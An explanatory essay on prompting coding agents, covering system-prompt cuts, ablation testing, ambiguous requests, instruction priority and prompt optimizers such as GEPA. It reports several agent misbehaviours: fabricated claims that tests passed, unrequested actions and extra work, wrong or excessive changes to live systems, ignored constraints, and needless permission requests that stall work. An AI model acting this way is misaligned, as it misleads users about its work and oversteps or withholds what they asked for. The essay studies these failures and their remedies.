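Anthropic's employees had worked under similar limits for some time. On March 31, people discovered that Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Code's source code. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) reports that the employees' version had the 25-word and 100-word limits, while the public version only told Claude to be "extra concise". The employees' version also sent larger changes to a second agent, which tried to break them before Claude could report that it was finished.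 This check may have hidden some of the harm. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

The limit probably had little benefit. According to *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* (2026), the internal limits reduced output tokens by about 1.2%. The reduction may have been larger on the wordier Opus 4.7.

Anthropic doesn't explain why a limit on prose affected code. The reason may be that the text between tool calls stays in the prompt, so a note about what the agent has found can help it many rounds later. A limit of 25 words leaves little room for such notes. Anthropic also says the limit caused the problem "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same two sentences might be harmless in a different prompt.

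### OpenAI's figures for leaner prompts

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared longer and leaner system prompts in a sample of its internal coding-agent runs. The leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and expects results to vary with the kind of work. It doesn't report how many runs it sampled or what the longer prompts contained, so developers can't tell how much unnecessary text those prompts had.

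Shortening a system prompt can save far more tokens than the deleted text contains, because the harness resends the prompt in every round. Suppose an agent works for 50 rounds and the conversation averages 10,000 tokens in length. With 12,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, the total input is 1.1 million tokens. Cutting the standing text to 4,000 tokens reduces the total by 36%, to 700,000.

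However, OpenAI charges less for repeated input that it has stored from an earlier round. If the leaner prompts had reduced only this input, the cost would have fallen much less than the token count. Cost and token count fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the agents also took fewer steps or wrote less, unless OpenAI left the discount out of its cost calculation.

### The 80% cut to Claude Code's prompt

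Shihipar publicly described the cut before Anthropic published its article on July 24. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* summarizes his account that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions. In his account, the prompts grew as models became better at understanding them, and the newest models do better with short prompts again.

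He told Willison that the cut also applied to Claude Opus 4.8. That model arrived in Claude Code in the last week of May, according to Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026*, so many users may have used the shorter prompt for weeks before hearing about it.

The rule on code comments shows the change most clearly. The old prompt told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and never to write more than one short line. The new one tells it to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Anthropic says the old rule was wrong for some requests, but it accepted this because older models so often wrote incorrect comments.

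The table shows what each rule would mean for four tasks in the booking service, if Claude followed it literally.

| Task | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function in a file with few comments | No comment | No comment |
| Add a function to a file in which each one has a five-line description | One short line at most | A five-line description |
| Handle the night the clocks go back, in a file with few comments | One short line at most | Probably no comment, though readers would need one |
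| Start a new program in an empty folder | No comments | No existing code to match |

The new rule is better for the second task but not for the third. It works for the last two only if the model uses good judgment, so Anthropic gives it only to its most capable models.

Anthropic presents the old rule as an example of early Claude Code guidance. But according to *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source*, the "no comments" default was still only in the employees' version at the end of March 2026. The public version may therefore have had this wording for only a few months.

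Anthropic didn't simply delete everything it took out of the system prompt.

| Text in the old prompt | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|
| Strict rules, such as the one on comments | Deleted many and reworded others |
| Examples of how to use tools | Deleted them and relied on clearer tool parameters |
| Tool instructions that also appeared in the tool descriptions | Kept only the copy in the tool descriptions |
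| Procedures for code review and for verifying changes | Moved them into skills |

The to-do list tool shows how parameters can replace examples. Each item has a status, which must be "pending", "in_progress" or "completed". From those three values, Claude can infer most of what it would learn from an example about updating the list. The rule that only one item should be in progress at a time is given in a single sentence.

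Once a procedure is in a skill, the agent has to recognize when to use it. Anthropic says Claude Code has become very good at this. In OctoBench, however, instructions in skills were a weak point even for Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the models that now use the shorter prompt.

Anthropic still considers the system prompt important. It says the prompt is for telling Claude which product it is operating in and what it is doing there. Claude Code users will probably never need to change the system prompt, but Anthropic advises developers who build their own harness to spend a lot of time on theirs.

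### Checking the size of the cut

Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, including past versions, but not Claude Code's. To read Claude Code's prompt, outsiders have to intercept it when the program sends it to the model or extract it from the program's code.

Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* gives word counts from a prompt that its author captured while using Claude Code.

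| Model | Words in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, before the cut | 2,686 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, memory on | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, memory off | 514 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,094 |

The prompt shrank by 69% with memory on and 81% with memory off, so Anthropic's figure matches the capture if Anthropic didn't count the instructions for using memory. Anthropic might also have cut more text between the capture and its July article. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still had rules such as "don't add abstractions" and "don't add error handling".

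Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) provides a partial check. Piebald, which makes software for working with AI agents, extracts the text of Claude Code's prompts from each release. In the June 22 version, the general instructions for using memory took up 391 tokens, or about 290 words, which is close to the 316-word difference between the two Opus 4.8 counts.

Piebald also shows why a single percentage can mislead. Claude Code assembles its prompt from many pieces, depending on the settings and the situation, and uses other prompts for separate model calls. Piebald lists 515 pieces in all. The longest include a two-part prompt of more than 16,000 tokens for a security monitor that checks an agent's actions against a list of rules. Anthropic made the main prompt much shorter, but Claude Code still depends on a lot of written instructions.

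*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that in September 2025 Claude Code's system prompt had 169 lines and its tool descriptions had 851. With those proportions, removing 80% of the system prompt would shorten the two together by only 13%. The proportions have probably changed, since Claude Code now loads some tool descriptions only when the agent needs them.

### How surplus instructions can hurt

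An unnecessary instruction uses tokens, and an agent that follows it may do unnecessary work, as in the ETH Zurich trial of instruction files. The instruction can also conflict with others. When Anthropic read records of its staff's sessions, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the contradiction first.

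A rule can also be right for most tasks and wrong for the rest. If a prompt had ten rules like the ones Wu's team found, each right for 90% of tasks, and their exceptions were unrelated, at least one rule would be wrong in 65% of tasks. The April limit of 25 words between tool calls had this problem because it allowed no exceptions, even when the agent had found something complicated. The limit on final responses did allow exceptions.

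OpenAI suggests getting short answers from GPT-5.6 by specifying what an answer must keep and what to cut first. Its sample prompt asks for the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next action. The model then trims introductions, repetition and reassurance first. GPT-5.6 also writes more concisely than GPT-5.5 by default, so OpenAI warns that an old "Be concise" instruction can now make answers too brief.

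OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that detailed procedures written for older models can "narrow the model's search space" or make its answers mechanical. Suppose the booking service's system prompt required the agent to investigate every bug by reading the page's code, then the database code, then the tests. If a bug came from the server's clock settings, the agent would read three sets of files before it looked in the right place, and it might settle on a wrong explanation first.

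Product Compass reports a similar experience. Its author had Claude Fable 5 read the 166 instruction files his agents use and flag rules written for weaker models, such as an order to restate the plan before acting. He says deleting those rules improved the results, but gives no measurements.

These explanations fit OpenAI's results better than Anthropic's. If conflicts and wrong rules had been doing much harm in Claude Code, deleting them should have raised its scores, but Anthropic reports only that scores didn't fall. The capable models may already have been working around the bad rules with some extra reasoning. Or the rules may mostly have affected parts of the output that coding evaluations don't measure, such as comments.

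### What the evaluations could detect

"No measurable loss" means any loss was too small for Anthropic's evaluations to detect, or of a kind they don't measure. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks it used, so it's hard to judge how large a loss could be.

Small losses are difficult to detect. If a new instruction lowers an agent's success rate from 60% to 57%, a developer who runs 500 tasks once with each prompt will find a statistically significant drop only about one time in six. Khatri's estimate for a 10-point effect implies that detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,300 to 2,200 tasks, because halving the effect size quadruples the number of tasks needed.

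The April result has the opposite weakness, because a company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see one drop by 3% by chance. The drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic gives no margin of error. Deleting the limit was still sensible, because the limit saved few tokens and a real 3% loss would have affected every user.

Testing the whole 80% cut at once can detect some losses that testing each line separately would miss. If twenty deleted lines had each raised the score by 0.3 points, no realistic test would detect the loss of any one of them, but removing all twenty would lower the score by 6 points. A drop that large would probably have appeared in Anthropic's results, so the cut is unlikely to have done much harm to the abilities that the evaluations measure.

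Wu told Willison that her team mainly tests whether Claude makes the right decisions, fixes the bug and passes all the tests when it has the full code and a complete definition of the task. The team's tests for behavior that annoys users don't yet cover everything. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the system prompt was an improvement, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence."

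Many of the deleted rules concerned things that coding evaluations hardly measure, such as excessive comments or planning documents left in the project, because these don't affect whether the code passes its tests. Anthropic's result is good evidence that its newest models don't need those rules to solve well-defined coding tasks, but much weaker evidence about style or vague requests.

The case for cutting is weaker still for other companies' prompts. Anthropic can adjust the model's default behavior in training, and another company's prompt is likely to contain more facts and decisions that the model couldn't infer. The booking company could probably delete "write clean code", but it would have to keep "Do not rename columns in the bookings table" even if no evaluation tested it.

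### Removing one group at a time

OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt and a set of tools that already work. The developer removes one group of instructions, examples or tools, reruns the same evaluations, and then repeats this with the next group. OpenAI advises keeping examples and style guidance that express a product requirement or correct a problem the developer has measured.

Suppose the booking company's prompt has grown to four groups of instructions. The company has 200 past tasks to test with, and it also counts how often the agent forgets the changelog. The results below are invented.

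| Group removed | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Missing changelog entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | $0.50 | 2% |
| General advice on clean code | 141 | $0.47 | 2% |
| Steps for investigating bugs | 143 | $0.41 | 3% |
| Commands for running tests | 110 | $0.62 | 2% |
| Project conventions | 139 | $0.49 | 71% |

The company can delete the first two groups, since this lowers the cost and the small differences in tasks solved could easily be due to chance. It should keep the test commands. If the company counted only solved tasks, the project conventions would look as useless as the advice on clean code. For each group, a developer therefore needs at least one measure of what it is meant to achieve.

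Testing the removal of each group separately can hide duplicates. If two groups both contain the test command, removing either one changes nothing, so a developer might conclude that both are unnecessary and delete them, leaving the agent without the command. After each deletion, the next comparison should therefore start from the shortened prompt, and a final run should compare the finished prompt with the original.

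A single line can matter as much as a whole group of lines. The April length limit had 22 words, less than 1% of the old prompt as captured by Product Compass. But testing every line separately takes many more runs and produces more false alarms, so it makes sense to test groups first and split a group only when removing it changes something.

A model can suggest which instructions to test. Claude Code now has a `/doctor` command that proposes cuts to a user's skills and CLAUDE.md. In Product Compass's audit, Fable 5 found a fixed date that had given every session the wrong day. But a model's opinion that a rule is unnecessary is only a reason to test that rule, because the model can't observe how it would behave over hundreds of runs without the rule.

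After the April mistake, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the ablations. Changes that might make Claude less capable now get a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic also instructed its coding agents, in its CLAUDE.md, to apply any change meant for one model only to that model. It had written the length limit to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness, but the limit had also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

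A prompt that passes these tests can become outdated with the next model. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) compares Anthropic's chat prompts for Fable 5.0 and 5.1 and concludes that models' quirks keep changing. A developer who records the reason for each instruction and the test that showed it was needed can rerun that test on a new model and delete the instruction if the problem is gone.

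## Ambiguous requests and conflicting instructions

The request to fix the booking service's calendar is underspecified because it leaves open whose time zone the page should show. No result can satisfy a *contradictory* request, such as "fix the calendar, but don't change any files." More information resolves an underspecified request, but a contradiction remains until someone decides which instruction takes priority.

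In experiments from 2026, agents mostly guessed when their instructions were incomplete, and they asked least often about what they were allowed to do. A few sentences in the prompt can still change how readily a current model acts, asks questions, or reports that work is unfinished.

### Every model needs a default

Suppose two users type "Can you suggest some changes to the calendar page?" One wants a list of ideas, and the other is politely asking the agent to edit the page. A model with no other clue will disappoint one of them, however capable it is. Anthropic offers developers two opposite blocks of text for the system prompt. With the first, Claude infers the most useful action and carries it out, while with the second, it researches and recommends until the user explicitly asks for a change.

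Asking the user is also a default, and *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks: interruption, delay, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. The paper argues that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. In the simplest version, the agent multiplies the chance of a wrong guess by the harm that guess would do, then compares the result with the harm of asking. The figures below are invented.

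| Open question | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The color of a button, user at the desk | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Guess |
| The calendar's time zone, user at the desk | 20% | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| The calendar's time zone, user asleep | 20% | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 8 hours | Guess and say so |
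| Which old bookings to delete, user asleep | 5% | 400 hours | 20 hours | 8 hours | Wait |

The right choice about the time zone depends on whether the user is awake. The agent can't tell this from the code, but a developer can state it in the prompt. The calculation also assumes the user knows the answer, but users don't always have one for what Shihipar, at Anthropic, calls unknowns.

### Two models with opposite tendencies

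According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. It can therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. To counter this, OpenAI supplies text that has the model treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, and not stop after proposing a plan. Another passage has it finish everything the user has already authorized before it asks for approval, so the user has something concrete to approve.

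Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 occasionally errs in the other direction, taking actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or creating a backup copy of the code. The suggested remedy is to tell Claude to report its findings and stop when the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud. Before a restart, a deletion or a change of settings, Claude should also check that the evidence supports that specific action.

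Suppose the user types, "Can you see why late bookings show up on the wrong day?" An agent given OpenAI's text would probably fix the bug, while one given Anthropic's would explain it and wait. Each text corrects one model's tendency, so a developer who gave OpenAI's text to Fable 5 might strengthen the habit that Anthropic is trying to restrain.

The models differ in degree, since Fable 5 also sometimes asks for needless permission. The two companies' texts also agree on most of the exceptions. Under both, the agent may stop before a destructive or irreversible step. Under Anthropic's, it may also stop when the scope really changes or when it needs input that only the user can provide. Neither company says how often Astra asks or how often Fable 5 oversteps.

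Their newer models still need some of this text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that when the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The new sample prompt tells it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and keep working. Developers can also give the model a tool for asking a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This removes most of the downside of asking in the table's third row, because the agent no longer sits idle for eight hours.

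Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a similar problem, in which the model sometimes interrupts complex unattended work to ask permission for a step that the original request already covered. The suggested remedy is several paragraphs long, but Anthropic attributes much of its effect to the opening, which states that the user isn't watching. A model couldn't infer that from the code. Anthropic warns that the same text may make the model less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous.

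When asked for an open-ended feature, Fable 5.1 may also add unrequested work, such as fixing nearby code or leaving behind more test files than the change needs. An instruction to report such extras instead of building them reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in task success. Anthropic lists approvals, finishing long tasks and "caution that builds up" among the differences that developers should know about in Fable 5.2.

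### How often agents notice a gap

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 tasks with complete instructions and six weaker versions of each. In three versions, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous. In the other three, one of these is missing. For example, one task originally asked for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file without saying what to produce. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

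An agent succeeded if it completed the original task and obeyed the original constraints. No user answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. If an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the complete instructions. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions. The table shows the percentages for the weaker versions.

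| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Missing | Ambiguous, if someone had answered | Missing, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints | 33.7 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 3.2 |

The damage from missing constraints was the hardest to see, because agents finished these tasks as often as they did with complete instructions. But they complied with the constraints in only 4.7% of runs when the instructions omitted them, compared with 98.7% when the instructions included them. A person with the same incomplete instructions might have broken the constraints too, and the test environments contained tools that reached protected data, which made violations more likely than in most projects. Still, the result is strong evidence for writing constraints down.

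The agents seldom asked about permissions, either. The estimates imply that they asked in about 30% of runs with a missing goal and about 4% of runs with missing constraints, assuming that runs that stopped for a question would otherwise have failed. An agent can't easily continue without a goal, but a missing constraint doesn't stop it, so nothing prompts it to ask.

How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of five on the weaker versions. A developer who compares models only on well-specified tasks could therefore pick the wrong one for users who write vague requests. All runs had a five-minute limit, so the results may not apply to agents that have hours to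 investigate.

Gaps are also hard to notice in research questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. They first examined 203 cases in which one of three junior researchers reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final question included information missing from the first, most often its scope, such as a period or a population. The team then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete questions to three agents, two using small models trained for research and one using GPT-5.4.

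Removing the scope or the technical terms made the reports considerably less useful for the original question. The citations remained about as accurate as before, so checking them would not reveal the problem. The agents most often showed no sign of noticing the missing information. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking.

Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports without one in three of four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed mainly the larger gaps, which were harder to fill by guessing. If so, stating the assumption didn't cause the loss, and it still lets the user see what the agent assumed and correct it.

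### Guesses that change live systems

A wrong guess by an agent that manages servers can destroy data, not just waste time as it would in a report. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of code or canceling a release. Each kind had 32 versions of the request, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and identified the target, and in whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents could act without confirmation, and a program compared the system before and after.

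Depending on the combination, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. (The paper's introduction counts only runs in which the agent acted, while its abstract refers to all runs.) An ordinary team should expect much lower rates, because only two of the 32 versions fully stated both the action and the target. Vague targets such as "the old one" caused most of the changes to the wrong object.

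More worryingly, agents were hardly less likely to act when the request indicated that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. By the reasoning in the first table, they should have been much more cautious, since a wrong guess was just as likely and would do far more harm. A developer therefore can't rely on a mention of the live system to make the agent careful, and needs to state which actions require approval.

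Some very short requests are less ambiguous than they look. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a private test by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. One of its tasks is an error report with the single word "fix". Fable 5 scored 72.9% on the whole test at its highest effort setting, a record at the time. Anthropic published this customer story to promote its model, but the score is plausible. The agent can usually work out what is wrong from the error report and the code, and it can run the program to check its fix. It could not have learned from the code whose time zone the restaurant prefers.

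### What questions achieve

Pu and colleagues deleted one or two important details from tasks in an existing tool-use benchmark and gave agents a tool for questioning the user. A model played the user. It knew the missing details, answered questions about them, and told the agent to use its best judgment on anything else. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three runs succeeded.

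| Model | One detail missing, no questions | One missing, questions allowed | Two missing, no questions | Two missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Every model did better when it could ask questions. Surprisingly, four of the five then did slightly better with two details missing than with one. The two results come from different tasks, only 100 in all, so this could be chance, but two missing details may also be easier to notice than one. The researchers found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than leaving the detail out, because the agent confidently assumed it knew which file was meant.

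The AM-Bench estimates for goals fit this explanation. Without answers, agents did half as well with a missing goal as with an ambiguous one, but with answers they would have done slightly better with the missing goal. The same reversal didn't occur for context or constraints. This suggests that a prompt should say when a point is undecided. "Time zone not decided, ask Maria" is more likely to produce a question than "use the appropriate time zone".

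Asking more questions doesn't always help. Pu and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 asked too many and the Gemini models too few. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often leveled off or fell as agents asked more, partly because the answers added irrelevant text to the context window. A good test therefore has to penalize both asking too many questions and asking too few. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the HiL-Bench benchmark does this.

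Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. In one test, an agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a clarifying question for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary 84% of the time. Newer models may need less prompting about when to ask, although the right threshold will still depend on how much a mistake would harm the user.

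### Which instruction takes priority

Model developers deal with contradictions partly by ranking the sources of instructions, as OpenAI does with the roles in its interface. Because the system prompt outranks the user, a restaurant company can forbid its agent to reveal other diners' bookings, and a diner shouldn't be able to lift the ban by asking. Models learn this order in training, so they have a strong tendency to follow it but can still break it. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, some models sometimes broke a plainly worded rule and followed it more often when the wording was stricter.

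The ranking was easier to apply when a prompt had two authors. The instruction file arrives as a user message, so it has the same role as the request the user has just typed. When an agent opens a skill by reading its file, the text arrives as a tool result, just as a stranger's web page does. The agent should follow the skill and ignore any orders on the web page, even though both have the same role.

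GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely than its predecessors, and OpenAI says it can be more sensitive to text in skills and instruction files. If a skill is unclear or conflicts with another instruction, the model may pause and leave the work unfinished. Suppose the booking service's `regression-test` skill required a person to approve each new test, and the user had asked for a finished fix by morning. A model that tries to follow both instructions and tends to ask before proceeding might write the test, then stop and wait for approval.

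OpenAI's first remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt giving the user's explicit instructions priority over a skill's. Its second is to have the model name the skill that made it pause, quote the responsible line, and separate what the line requires from the model's own interpretation. A model can be wrong about why it stopped, but a developer can look up the line and see whether it is a plausible cause. In its guide to GPT-6.2, OpenAI no longer includes this advice and doesn't say whether the problem has gone away.

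A sentence that ranks instructions by priority can have a large effect, as it did in the study of outdated instruction files. But no single ranking is right for every conflict, as these examples from the booking service show.

| Conflict | What should prevail | How to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md requires a changelog entry, but the user says to skip it | The user's request | A sentence giving the user priority over project habits |
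| AGENTS.md describes an email module that the team has replaced | The current code | Delete the line |
| AGENTS.md forbids renaming a column, but the user asks for a new name | Neither, until someone checks the accounting software | An instruction to report the conflict and ask |
| The system prompt forbids payments, but the user says a refund is approved | The system prompt | No tool that can send money |

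In the third conflict, the maintainers know something that the user may not. A rule that the user always takes priority would let the agent rename the column and break the accounts. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the user priority only over style and procedure. A rule that must hold even when a user objects belongs in the system prompt, preferably backed by a check in code.

### Honest reports and payments

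An agent may report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. For long runs, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against a tool result from the same session before reporting it, and to say what remains unverified. In Anthropic's tests, this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic gives no figures, so it isn't clear how common false reports were without this instruction.

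The instruction probably works because it specifies a check the model can carry out. The output of every test is already in the context window, unless the harness has compacted it away, so the model only has to look. An instruction to "be honest" would leave the model to decide what counts as evidence. If `make test` had timed out in the booking service, an agent following Anthropic's text would find no result to support "all tests pass" and would have to report the timeout.

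A stricter version appears in the block of text that Anthropic recommends for agents that handle payments or financial records. There, the agent may say that it made a check only if a tool result showed this before it acted. Otherwise it has to name the person who told it. Besides forbidding Claude to send money, the block covers several other kinds of conduct:

- **Account numbers.** Claude uses the last four digits where those are enough. Anthropic recommends this part for any agent that handles customer records, including those that never touch a payment.
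- **Figures.** If a manager wants a report to show 40 diners and the records show 34, the main version keeps 34. The 40 can appear only in a separate, labeled scenario, even if the manager knows that the records differ.
- **Messages.** Claude doesn't send a message in a person's name unless that person has approved it or the message says that an assistant wrote it.

Anthropic tells developers to copy the block word for word, except when the agent is meant to send payments. It doesn't explain why the wording matters, but the likely reason is that Anthropic tested this version and Claude might behave differently with a paraphrase. Its block on children's medicine, which developers should also copy exactly, comes in four wordings for different models. In one, Claude must not state any dose without the product's label, even a dose it remembers. Another adds a rule for users who mention emotional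 distress. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect a single wording of such high-stakes instructions to work equally well on all its models.

The payments block can also conflict with Anthropic's sample prompt for risky actions in general, which lets Claude proceed once the user has agreed. The payments block forbids Claude to send money even if the user agrees. Anthropic tells developers that the payments rule overrides the sample, and advises them to test the block on their own tasks because it can change how Claude handles ordinary work.

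The block guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything, so Anthropic recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. Approval works only if the person reads the request. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily approve a bad payment.

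## Prompts tuned by software

Software can also write and test prompts. A *prompt optimizer* has a model propose changes to a prompt, scores each version on a set of examples, and keeps the versions that do best. The model that uses the prompt stays the same, so if the tuned prompt does clearly better on new examples, the improvement must come from the text, whether a person or a program wrote it.

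Such searches often succeed. In 2025, the optimizer GEPA raised the average scores of two smaller models by 10 and 12 points. In 2026, a research agent running GPT-5.4 gained 8 points on topics not used in the optimization. But the gains are much smaller when the starting prompt is already good. With few examples, the optimizer's own scores can also overstate the gains by a factor of two or more.

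### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of examples, a way of scoring the results, and a function that explains each score in words. GEPA splits the examples into a training set and a validation set, scores the starting prompt on the validation set, and then repeats these steps:

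1. It picks one prompt from its pool of candidates.
2. It runs that prompt on a few training examples and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool results.
3. It collects a score and written feedback for each run, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A model reads the prompt, the records and the feedback, diagnoses what went wrong, and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples. If the score improves, it scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards it.

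When GEPA has spent its budget of runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA doesn't simply pick the best prompt so far. Suppose three candidate prompts have these results on four validation examples, where 1 means success.

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
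| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GEPA ignores A because B does at least as well on every example. It keeps C, which has the lowest average, because C solves an example that the others don't. It then chooses between B and C at random, weighted by the number of examples on which each is best, so it has a 75% chance of revising B and a 25% chance of revising C. On four tasks, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimizer always revised the prompt with the highest average.

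### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA on six tasks with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. HotpotQA and HoVer require information from several Wikipedia articles, IFBench tests whether a system follows precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can get help from an outside model without revealing personal data. The other two tasks test mathematics. The table shows scores out of 100.

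| Task | Qwen3 8B, start | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GEPA's runs | GPT-4.1 Mini, start | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
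| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

Reinforcement learning had 24,000 runs per task and still did worse than GEPA on five of the six tasks. It won on AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems, so its lead was about two problems. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the best rival prompt optimizer gained 6 points on average, half as much as GEPA. Tuning the prompts for all six tasks on that model cost $86.

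However, GEPA had more information than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning learned from a single score per run, while GEPA also had written feedback, which for HotpotQA listed the documents the system still had to find. Using such feedback is an advantage of working in text, but the results might differ on a task where nobody can explain the score. Reinforcement learning might also have caught up with more training, since some projects use hundreds of thousands of runs.

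### What a tuned prompt contains

The HotpotQA system searches once with the user's question, summarizes what it finds, and has the model write a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini is more than a page long. It explains that the first search used the original question, that the second should find documents the first one missed, and that merely rephrasing the question won't do this. In one of its examples, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

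Much of this is information about the system that the model didn't have, and a competent engineer would probably have included it in a first draft of the prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini's 31-point gain on HotpotQA therefore shows the value of a good prompt over a nearly empty one, but not that GEPA writes better prompts than an expert.

Optimizers can also add useless text. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to tune the two system prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The optimizer added sensible rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation, and checking that the cited page supports the claim. But nearly half of the tuned text was training questions with their answers.

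This answer key had no visible benefit. The tuned prompt gained 9 points out of 100 on the 24 training questions, about the same as the 8 points it gained on unrelated topics. Two later candidates had even more text and more capitalized "CRITICAL" instructions, and both scored lower, although 24 validation tasks are too few to be sure the additions did harm.

### Growing a list instead of rewriting it

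GEPA has a model rewrite a whole prompt at a time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agentic Context Engineering* that repeated rewriting can destroy useful detail. In their example, a model kept notes for an agent working in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached with no notes. The researchers call this *context collapse*. They also describe a *brevity bias*, in which optimizers drift toward short, generic instructions.

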